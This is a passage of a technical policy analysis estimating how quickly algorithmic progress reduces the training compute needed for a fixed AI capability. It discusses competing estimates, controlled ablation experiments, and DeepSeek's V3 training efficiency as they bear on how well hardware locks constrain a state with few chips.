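Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the 2025 benchmark paper, criticised Scher's result in an online exchange. Shah argued that the result was mainly due to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model of similar capability would look like a great advance. Shah also saw the variation in rates between levels as a sign that the method was unreliable. Even with only the most trustworthy compute estimates, one level gave a rate of 1.2 and another gave more than 19,000.

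Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his claim about the two models had been wrong, but still considered this a large change for so few data points and preferred the median. Scher conceded that the method could not produce a precise number, but argued that most of the results were well above 3. Shah agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up progress.

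The estimate could also shift because developers of closed models rarely disclose their compute, so those models are mostly missing from the data. For instance, OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, so including it might have made that line less steep. Shah expected the absence of closed models to lower the estimated rate more often than raise it.

Shah's distinction between efficient and inefficient starting points also affects how an analyst should use the rate. If C₀ comes from an inefficient model such as Grok 3, the requirement may fall very quickly at first because a competent developer can avoid the waste. A low C₀ from an efficient model already includes much of that saving, so combining it with a high g from inefficient models would count that saving twice.

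### Training aimed at benchmarks

If developers tune newer models to well-known tests, all these methods will overstate g, because they judge capability by benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect by comparing nine benchmarks on which a leading developer had publicly reported results with ten on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 capability units better on the first set, but the difference was not statistically significant. At a k of 0.168, 0.12 units correspond to about a twofold difference in compute. Even if the whole difference came from tuning that began during a two-year period, it would reduce an estimated rate of 6 to about 4. The test is crude, though, because developers can tune a model to a benchmark without publishing the score.

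How fast the required compute falls also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate roughly the best score a model could achieve on six benchmarks with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of the six, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, which suggests that the best models at a given amount of compute gained little in efficiency. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. The compute a state needs for capabilities similar to those four benchmarks may therefore fall more slowly than the general estimates suggest.

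### Compute the estimates leave out

After pretraining, developers improve a model further with methods such as reinforcement learning, and this post-training affects the two estimates in opposite ways. The 2024 study doesn't count the capability that post-training adds, so it probably understates total progress. Scher's analysis includes that capability, but its compute figures generally cover only pretraining, which makes newer models appear to have needed less compute than they did. Scher says post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of his models, though he names Grok 4 as an exception. The omission will matter more as developers use more reinforcement learning.

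For distilled models, the figures also usually omit the compute used to train the larger model. This omission is reasonable for a state that can download the larger model or buy its outputs, so Scher keeps distilled models in his sample. Ho and colleagues excluded them from their main analysis because they were measuring the frontier, but including them changed the result only from 6 to 5.

The estimates also omit the inference cost of longer reasoning. Scher considers this a minor problem because most individual tasks are cheap even with long reasoning, and he cites a study in which AI developed cyberattacks for about $24 per success. Shah disagrees about harder tasks, where inference can cost so much that the model isn't worth using.

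In the Qwen comparison, the newer model generated about seven times as many tokens on the index as the older one. But it has 22 times fewer active parameters, so by the usual rule of two FLOP per active parameter per token, it did about a third of the arithmetic. In this case, at least, the developers saved training compute without increasing the arithmetic needed to run the model.

### Whitfill's argument about bias

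The 2024 statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption is false and can distort the result, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit will attribute to data some of the gains that came from methods, and so understate algorithmic progress. The error could also go the other way, because a developer with excellent methods may already be ahead with a modest dataset and have no reason to pay for a larger one. The fit would then underestimate how useful data are and overstate algorithmic progress.

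Whitfill finds some evidence that the 2024 study overstated the rate of progress. In experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, β, the exponent for data, is around 0.37, whereas the study estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so the study could have overstated it by a factor of about nine. This factor applies to the exponential growth rate, so if it held for the whole estimate, g would fall from 2.7 to about 1.1 per year. Epoch AI acknowledges in its newsletter that the objection could be devastating for the earlier result.

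Whitfill presents the ninefold figure as a first pass, since the studies could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill's simulations also show that the estimate could be too low or too high. When true data efficiency improved by 45% per year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods produced an estimate of 16.5%, while a correlation of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93%.

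Comparisons of individual models at the same performance do not depend on β, and they make a rate as low as 1.1 hard to believe. Epoch AI compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute but scored substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It then used the relationship between compute and scores in other GPT models to derive a rate of 2 to 5 per year.

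*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which is sceptical of high rates, discusses a comparison over a longer period. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later a model called nanochat matched it for $73, a 600-fold saving. The article attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 works out to 1.9 per year, or 1.7 after excluding an assumed factor of 2.5 for software that uses the hardware better without reducing the FLOP. This breakdown is a rough guess, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but the yearly gain is substantial even on this sceptical account.

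### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah each made a forecast that could test their views. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025. The model scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and Shah each predicted the lowest training compute of any model that would reach a score of 65 by 29 September 2026.

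Scher's central forecast was 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP (80% interval 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴), which implies a rate of 20. Shah's was 3 × 10²³ FLOP (interval 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴), which implies a rate of about 13. The two forecasts were much closer than a reader would expect from their argument. Shah added that this measure would probably overstate catch-up progress as he understood it.

The date has passed, but neither seems to have published a result. Scoring the forecasts would take some care because Artificial Analysis can change the benchmarks in its index, and the answer depends on the compute estimate for a single model.

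No newer observational estimate appears to have settled the matter either. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the group's work on the subject, includes no estimate of the rate after the February newsletter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, still takes its baseline from older figures near 3, including the 2024 language-model estimate and a rate of 2.5 for image classification.

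Figures from before 2024 may be too low for the present. According to Epoch AI, the best models have improved by 14 points per year on its capability index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. More compute explains part of this increase, so it does not translate directly into a higher g.

### Low, middle and high rates

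For the rest of the estimate, 3, 10 and 30 are reasonable low, middle and high values of g. They are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The table applies them to a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Rate per year (g) | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP required after one year | FLOP required after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (low) | 25 months | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 (middle) | 12 months | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
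| 30 (high) | 8 months | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |

The low rate is close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining and to the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for inference. It leaves out most of the recent gains from post-training, and both Scher and Shah consider it too low for catch-up. Some measurements are lower still, such as the rate of about 1.6 per year that Gundlach reports in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, from controlled experiments with data and model size held fixed. Results from small training runs are evidence about whether a small builder gets the full gain, so an analyst should correct for them separately and not also lower g for the same reason.

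The middle rate is both Epoch AI's best guess and the median from the line method in the 2025 benchmark paper. It lies between that paper's main estimate of 6 and Scher's median of 16, and is slightly below the rate in Shah's forecast.

The high rate of 30 is somewhat above Scher's overall estimate of 20 and the average of 25 that his data give without the 45-point level. A rate of 60 is possible for a year, particularly if the first model to reach the capability was inefficient, but the headline figure depends too much on the 45-point level to serve as a general assumption. Even 30 becomes doubtful over longer periods. Three years at that rate would reduce the required compute 27,000-fold, but several of the lines behind the high estimates cover less than nine months.

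## Checking whether the gains reach a builder with little compute

The middle and high rates come from large commercial models. A state with few unlocked chips might train a much smaller model, and the same improvements could save it a smaller share of the compute. Researchers call an efficiency gain scale-dependent if it is larger in large training runs than in small ones. The most direct way to look for this is a controlled experiment, in which researchers train models with old and new methods and keep everything else the same. So far, most of these experiments have used very small training runs.

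### Testing one improvement at a time

The 2024 statistical study of text prediction implies that the compute needed for a given loss fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They used a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. In tests called ablations, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

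The largest efficiency gain from a single component, 1.87-fold, came from a better way of normalising the signals inside the network. The AdamW optimiser, which determines how training adjusts the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain over a simpler method. Different schedules for the size of these adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Reverting four components together reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.33, although multiplying their separate effects would give 3.55. The researchers then compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard in language modelling before 2017. All the changes together improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, compared with a predicted 21.7. They liken an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine may run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit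 it, so the test exaggerates the new engine's contribution.

The experiments did not cover mixture-of-experts designs, better training data or better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens). Including rough figures from other papers for these three raises the total to about 76, but 22,000 is still 290 times as large.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each type:

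excess loss = A / C^α

Here C is training compute. The excess loss is the loss above about 1.9, the error that would remain even in a perfect model because text is partly unpredictable. The scaling exponent, α, determines how quickly extra compute reduces the excess. With the fitted exponents, halving the excess loss takes:

Transformer (α = 0.093): 2^(1/0.093) ≈ 1,700 times the compute

LSTM (α = 0.067): 2^(1/0.067) ≈ 31,000 times the compute

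Each halving of the excess loss multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 18. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9 at an excess loss of 3.4 to 29 at an excess loss of 2.5. Modern and older Transformers had nearly the same exponent (0.093 and 0.089), so the smaller improvements seem to save about the same share of compute at any size.

The researchers identify one other change whose benefit depends on scale, which is how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. A rule from 2020 put most additional compute into a bigger model, while the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule increases model size and data in equal proportion. The researchers did not test this change, but they calculated from published formulas that the older rule wastes little compute at around 10²⁰ FLOP and more in larger runs.

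They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. At that size, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold. Over eleven years, these totals equal an average yearly gain by a factor of 2.1 for the large run and 1.3 for the small one.

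The large-run figure is much less certain than the small-run one. The biggest LSTMs in the experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way gives a total gain of 485 to 35,860 times, or about 1.8 to 2.6 times per year. Few researchers still work on LSTMs, and better settings might have improved their scaling. Epoch AI also notes that scale-dependence could differ between small and large runs, which an extrapolation would miss.

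### Why the rate depends on the reference

Scale-dependent gains make it harder to say how fast algorithms are improving, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same methods but more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the model's efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% per year without any new discovery, because the gap widens with scale. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at an assumed factor of 2, so progress measured against that baseline would be zero.

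For a rebuilding state, the right reference is the method that produced the target model. A capability first reached in 2026 almost certainly came from a modern Transformer, so C₀ already includes the gain over LSTMs and the state cannot benefit from it again. The state needs improvements on current methods, which a high historical rate measured against LSTMs does not guarantee.

The same problem can distort the statistical estimates, which pool models of different sizes and dates. If newer methods make better use of scale and developers also use more compute every year, the fit may attribute gains from larger runs to the passage of time. Lines drawn through the models that needed the least compute to reach a fixed score are less affected, because larger frontier runs do not lower the compute needed for an old score. Scher's sample also begins in 2023, years after Transformers had replaced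 LSTMs, so that switch cannot explain its high rates.

### Better data or better models

The missing gains may also come from training data. A September 2026 experiment measured the contributions of data and model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one public model recipe (the network design, optimiser and settings) and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a small collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a large and heavily filtered web collection. The experimenters trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

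At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 per year (error range 1.49 to 1.65), which compounds to about 15 over six years. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, so the two savings clearly overlapped. The experimenters describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But even if the effects on scores add up, the compute savings need not multiply.

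The tests may also have favoured some datasets. The Pile, which includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with everyday English questions. Some of the newer recipes' main benefits also do not appear in small runs. Many model design changes since 2019 keep very large training runs stable, which saves no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP but may be essential at 10²⁵.

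Gundlach doubts that data quality explains most of the progress. His evidence comes from recent replications of GPT-2 and from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. With modern data, a replication of the largest GPT-2 needed three to four times fewer training tokens than the original, and a replication of the smallest needed about ten times fewer. However, OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset many times, which is inefficient. Gundlach estimates that for datasets of equal size, better quality alone accounted for a factor of 2 to 4. Fogelson, a co-author of the *Origin* paper, likewise said in an online comment that *Origin* does not claim that data must account for the progress it could not explain.

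| What changed | Training compute (FLOP) | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network design and training methods | 10¹⁶ | 2012–2023 | 1.3 |
| The same, extrapolated | 1.3 × 10²² | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Methods in the speedrun, with fixed data | about 10¹⁸ | 2019–2026 | 1.6 |
| The same, with a rough allowance for data | about 10¹⁸ | 2019–2026 | 2.2 |
| Model recipe only | 10¹⁹ | 2019–2025 | 1.24 |
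| Dataset only | 10¹⁹ | 2019–2025 | 1.51 |
| Recipe and dataset | 10¹⁹ | 2019–2025 | 1.57 |

All of these rates are below 3, the low value for g. They also come from tiny runs. A single H100 performs 10¹⁹ FLOP in about seven hours.

### Which improvements favour large or small runs

The gain from the mixture-of-experts design probably depends more on scale than Gundlach and colleagues assumed when they counted it as a constant factor of 2, based on earlier papers. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the design's advantage over ordinary ones grows with compute. They predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP and tested this by training two larger models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model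 performed slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute.

Reinforcement learning may also work better at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that a model has to solve some problems by itself before a developer can reinforce its successes, and that small models seem to stop improving much earlier than large ones. But nobody has measured this as a compute saving, and Forethought considers the evidence suggestive at best.

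Other improvements help small builders more. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimisers, carefully tuning each one. The fastest new ones were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. This decline may be partly avoidable, since *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports steady gains when researchers adjust the training settings correctly for each model size.

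The benefit of data filtering reverses more clearly as compute grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with and without the usual filters. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough, because large models learned something even from poor text and the filters had discarded most of the sample. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered data could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP. A rebuilding state would train with far less compute than that, so filtered data should remain useful to it.

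### How slow experiments and fast trends can both be right

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments measured loss on ordinary web text, whereas Scher's observational estimates used benchmark scores. Adding many worked mathematics problems to the training data can raise a model's mathematics score a lot without making it much better at predicting web pages. The experiments also leave out post-training and synthetic data (text written by other models), while the observational samples include models that benefited from both.

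A rough calculation shows that these differences could be large enough to reconcile the two sets of results. At g = 10, the compute requirement falls 100-fold in two years. The joint rate of 1.57 accounts for a factor of about 2.5, leaving a factor of 40. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks, which leaves a factor of 4. Distillation, synthetic data and the larger savings from mixture-of-experts designs could plausibly account for the rest. But reasoning models also need more inference, and the gains may overlap as they did in the ablations, so the calculation shows only that the two sets of results are compatible.

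Epoch AI credits both data and scale-dependence for the gains, but is not sure that the numbers support either explanation. It noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. That favours data as the explanation, since scale-dependent methods should bring larger gains mainly when training runs get bigger.

Repeating the recipe-and-dataset experiment at 10²² FLOP would help settle the question. If newer recipes saved much more compute there than at 10¹⁹ FLOP, small builders would be missing a large part of the progress. If the savings were similar, the fast observational rates would have to come mainly from data and post-training, which a small builder might also be able to use. One run of that size would occupy ten H100s for a month, so all 49 combinations would take about 490 H100-months. A large company could afford this, though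 post-training each model would add to the cost. The experimenters would also need tests that developers had not trained for, or they could mistake benchmark tuning for efficiency.

### Choosing a rate for the rebuilding state

Because g refers to a fixed capability, its relevance depends on whether researchers measured it on models about as capable as the one the state wants. The size of the state's chip stock matters only indirectly, because a state with few chips may have to aim for a less capable model.

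A state that wants a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP today is not a small builder in this sense, even if it has lost most of its chips. After two years at g = 3, it would still need 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 850 times the largest size to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves. Even 1,000 H100s can perform 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, more than 200 times that size. The low rates from runs of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP are weak evidence about training on this scale, so an analyst should keep the full range of 3, 10 and 30 for such a target. This also holds for weaker chips if the state can connect enough of them to complete the run.

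The rate should be lower for a small specialised model that the state trains from scratch with, say, 10²² or 10²³ FLOP. Reasonable low, middle and high values are 2, 3 and 10. The low value is close to the extrapolated rate without data improvements, and the middle value is close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining. The high value covers the possibility that distillation and well-chosen data work as well for the specialised task as they do for general models. These values are judgements, since no controlled experiment has measured progress at that size.

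This correction hardly affects the number of chips. On the earlier assumptions, 33 H100s can perform 10²³ FLOP in three months. After two years, the state would need about eight of them at g = 2 and four at g = 3. A state could probably find all 33, so at any plausible rate of efficiency gain, hardware locks would offer little protection against a model this small.

The correction matters more where rules or shortages limit builders to little compute for many years. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold per year. Forethought argues that if most gains are scale-dependent, the compute needed would fall more slowly for builders under the limit, and the limit would hold back dangerous capabilities for longer than the proposal assumes. It is hard to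 say how much longer, because the experiments used far less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

An analyst should also consider which gains the state can copy. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, argues that lagging developers catch up quickly because most progress comes from data, which they can extract by querying a leading model through its public interface. Training tricks and well-tuned settings are harder to copy because the model's outputs do not reveal them. If this is right, a small builder with access to strong models can obtain much of the recent progress without repeating the research, and an analyst should not lower g much for such a builder. Public datasets and open-weight models that the state downloaded before a seizure would reduce the compute it needs from the start, but further reductions would depend on whether it could still obtain new data and methods.

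## What DeepSeek's training runs show

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, trained a model close to the world's best on about 2,000 chips of a type that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy US export controls. It also published much more about the process than its larger competitors do. Its training runs are useful evidence because the controlled experiments on efficiency used tiny models, and most of the observational data come from companies with plenty of chips. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, some commentators concluded that limits on chips do not work.

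### One run on 2,048 chips

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.576 million.

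The usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives the training compute:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing this compute by the pretraining time gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits, and the H800's peak at that precision is about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so utilisation was about 17%. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives 23% because it assumes a slower version of the H800. Both figures are well below the typical 30–50%.

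Epoch AI finds it implausible that DeepSeek understated its costs, which many people suspected, because the reported chip-hours are, if anything, high for a model of this design.

The run also roughly matches the earlier conversion from FLOP to chips. At 10²¹ FLOP per chip per month, training V3 in 54 days should take about 1,850 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek used. The conversion assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic but had lower utilisation, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. Training in 8 bits is therefore not enough reason to double the estimated output per chip.

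*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out about five months earlier and performed about as well or worse. Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours, 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek. At 40% utilisation, that would be about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 13 times V3's pretraining compute. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, so V3's mixture-of-experts design could account for most of the difference.

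Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B is a poor basis for a yearly rate of progress. An 11-fold saving in five months would be equivalent to more than 300-fold per year, but Llama 3.1 405B is one of two models that Shah considered inefficient and blamed for exaggerated estimates of progress. In Epoch AI's comparison, the smaller Llama 3 70B took only about twice as much compute as V3, though it also performed significantly worse.

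### Where the savings come from

V3's largest saving is in arithmetic. Most of its layers contain 256 experts, of which each token uses eight, plus one that every token uses. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would need 18 times as much arithmetic, although it would probably perform better.

The experts sit on different chips, so if the model sends too many tokens to one expert, the other chips have to wait. Developers usually prevent this by penalising uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to the scores used to assign tokens to experts. It lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for idle ones. This evens out the work with little effect on quality.

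A second technique, compressed attention, saves memory. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations as it generates text, the model stores numbers for every earlier token, and with long texts these can fill much of a chip's memory. With standard attention, a model of V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed version with 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer, and reconstructs what it needs from them. Epoch AI notes that the reconstruction adds arithmetic when the model generates text. The technique therefore helps most where memory limits the work more than arithmetic does, mainly in inference and in the text-generation parts of reinforcement learning.

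Training in 8 bits instead of 16 in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations, and it halves the memory and bandwidth that the numbers take up. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, so a few unusually large numbers can ruin the precision of the rest. DeepSeek limits this damage by scaling numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It also adds up partial results at higher precision and keeps the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's.

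The remaining problem was communication. Mixture-of-experts models need a lot of it because every token has to be sent to its experts and back. DeepSeek found that sending data between servers took about as long as the calculations. Epoch AI estimates that one of the necessary exchanges, sent over the network between servers, would have taken more than 11 days of the 54-day run, and that all of them together could have taken longer than the whole run.

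DeepSeek's software splits the work into pieces and schedules them so that a chip calculates one piece while the data for another are in transit. It also sends each token to at most four servers, then passes it along the links inside each server, which are about three times as fast as the links between servers. This requires 20 of the H800's 132 processing units to handle communication instead of calculation. DeepSeek also had to write some of this software in low-level instructions specific to Nvidia chips.

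### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek says the $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not earlier research or experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The figure also prices the chips as if they were rented. At the H100's launch price of about $34,000, buying 2,048 chips would cost about $70 million. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. If these unconfirmed reports are right, V3's final training run used about 4% of the company's chips.

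The cost of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, caused similar confusion. R1 started from V3 and learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. In an updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reports that the work took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000. It used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train a first version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million from the settings published earlier, but warned that it was unsure how many answers the model had generated at each step.

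The $294,000 paid only for the last stage of training R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this was on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. The figure also leaves out preparatory experiments with a smaller model on older A100 chips. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* treated the $294,000 as a refutation of Amodei's forecast that training a new model could eventually cost over $100 billion, but that forecast was about future frontier models.

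A rebuilding state would not have to bear all the omitted costs, because DeepSeek has published its methods and the state could skip much of the research. It would still need engineers who could make the methods work on its own chips, and time for runs that fail. V3's training was unusually smooth, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes sudden jumps in the loss while training the next generation, which came back even after the company restarted from an earlier point. DeepSeek found two remedies but does not fully understand why they work. An estimate of rebuild time that assumes a single flawless run is therefore a minimum.

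### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei's essay, published shortly after R1, argues that V3 was an expected point on a falling cost curve. Amodei guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold per year, so matching US models from a year earlier should have cost about a quarter as much as training them did. He also estimates that V3 was weaker than those models by a factor of two in compute, which he considers generous to V3. V3 would therefore have been on trend at an eighth of their cost.

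Amodei says Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The trend predicts an eightfold saving, so V3, at $5.6 million, was no cheaper than expected if Sonnet cost about $45 million or less. In Amodei's view, the novelty was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

This argument relies on two guesses and an undisclosed cost, and Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and campaigns for stricter export controls. But a faster rate of progress would strengthen the argument. At the middle rate of tenfold per year, the expected saving would be 20-fold instead of eightfold, and V3 would be behind the trend. Epoch AI likewise attributed V3's advantage over Llama 3 70B to ordinary algorithmic progress, and judged that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading US companies in software efficiency.

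V3 is therefore no reason to raise g above the range of 3 to 30. It matters to the estimate mainly as evidence that a company outside the small group of leading US developers, using weakened chips, could achieve roughly the normal rate of progress.

### What the case implies for limits on chips

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from V3 that export controls cannot completely prevent a targeted country from developing near-frontier models. It adds that even the most effective hardware controls could not stop progress entirely.

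Amodei draws the opposite lesson. He argues that the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, and that a billion dollars of trade is much easier to hide than a hundred billion. Developers with more chips will also use DeepSeek's methods to train better models, which is an example of the performance effect.

The two positions are compatible because Amodei wants chip limits to preserve a lead. If the purpose is instead to keep a fixed capability out of reach, V3 is a serious warning that the limits could fail. A state with 1,100 unlocked H100s could match V3's training compute in three months, though it would not need to, because anyone can download V3's weights.

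V3 is a poor test of a complete ban, though. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which US rules allowed Nvidia to sell to China until October 2023, and Amodei thinks the company's chips probably arrived before then. A state could likewise train on unlocked chips it had bought before locks became standard.

People also disagree about how scarce chips were for DeepSeek. Amodei argues that the company was not much more constrained than its US competitors, because 50,000 chips would be within a factor of two or three of what those competitors had. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. But Amodei expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres, and DeepSeek's later publications suggest that the company did run short of compute.

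### Slow links and slow arithmetic

The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 for AI training and differs mainly in having slower links between chips in the same server. Epoch AI estimates that H800s can combine their results at around 100 gigabytes per second, compared with 225 for H100s. DeepSeek's software therefore had to make up for slower links, not slower arithmetic, and it did so well enough to train a leading model.

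*DeepSeek-V4* gives a condition for when software can hide communication completely:

C / B ≤ V_comp / V_comm

Here C is the chip's arithmetic speed and B is the bandwidth of its links. V_comp is the amount of calculation and V_comm is the amount of data to send, so the right-hand side is the number of FLOP the model performs for each byte it sends. For the expert layers of V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, this ratio is 6,144. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second then needs links of about 160 gigabytes per second, and faster links would help little. These numbers are for running the model, and training involves more communication.

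A slower chip meets the condition more easily: at a third of the speed, it needs only about 54 gigabytes per second to stay busy. But doing calculation and communication at the same time removes only the waiting, so it can at most halve the total time, and only if the two take equally long. DeepSeek's measurements are consistent with this limit. On Nvidia and Huawei chips, its method made V4's expert layers 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in ordinary inference, and up to 1.96 times as fast for tasks where delays matter most.

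Software can also compensate for limited memory. V3 recalculates some intermediate results during training instead of storing them. The model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reduces the arithmetic for long texts by comparing each new token with 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of the attention storage and 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needs. It also stores most of its experts' parameters in 4 bits each.

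No similar technique makes up for slow arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts design reduces the work by the same factor on any chip, and if the state's target is such a model, C₀ already includes that saving. Training in 8 bits helps only on chips that support it. If the H800 had been a tenth as fast, DeepSeek would have needed more than 20,000 of them to train V3 in the same time, before counting any loss of utilisation from the extra traffic. DeepSeek's success with the H800 is therefore good evidence that a state can cope with slow links, but weak evidence about much slower chips.

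### Compute in the later models

DeepSeek has since tripled the training compute of its largest model. It pretrained V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion. The table's compute figures use the same rule of six, and its last column uses the earlier assumption of 10²¹ FLOP per chip per month.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | H100s for a three-month run |
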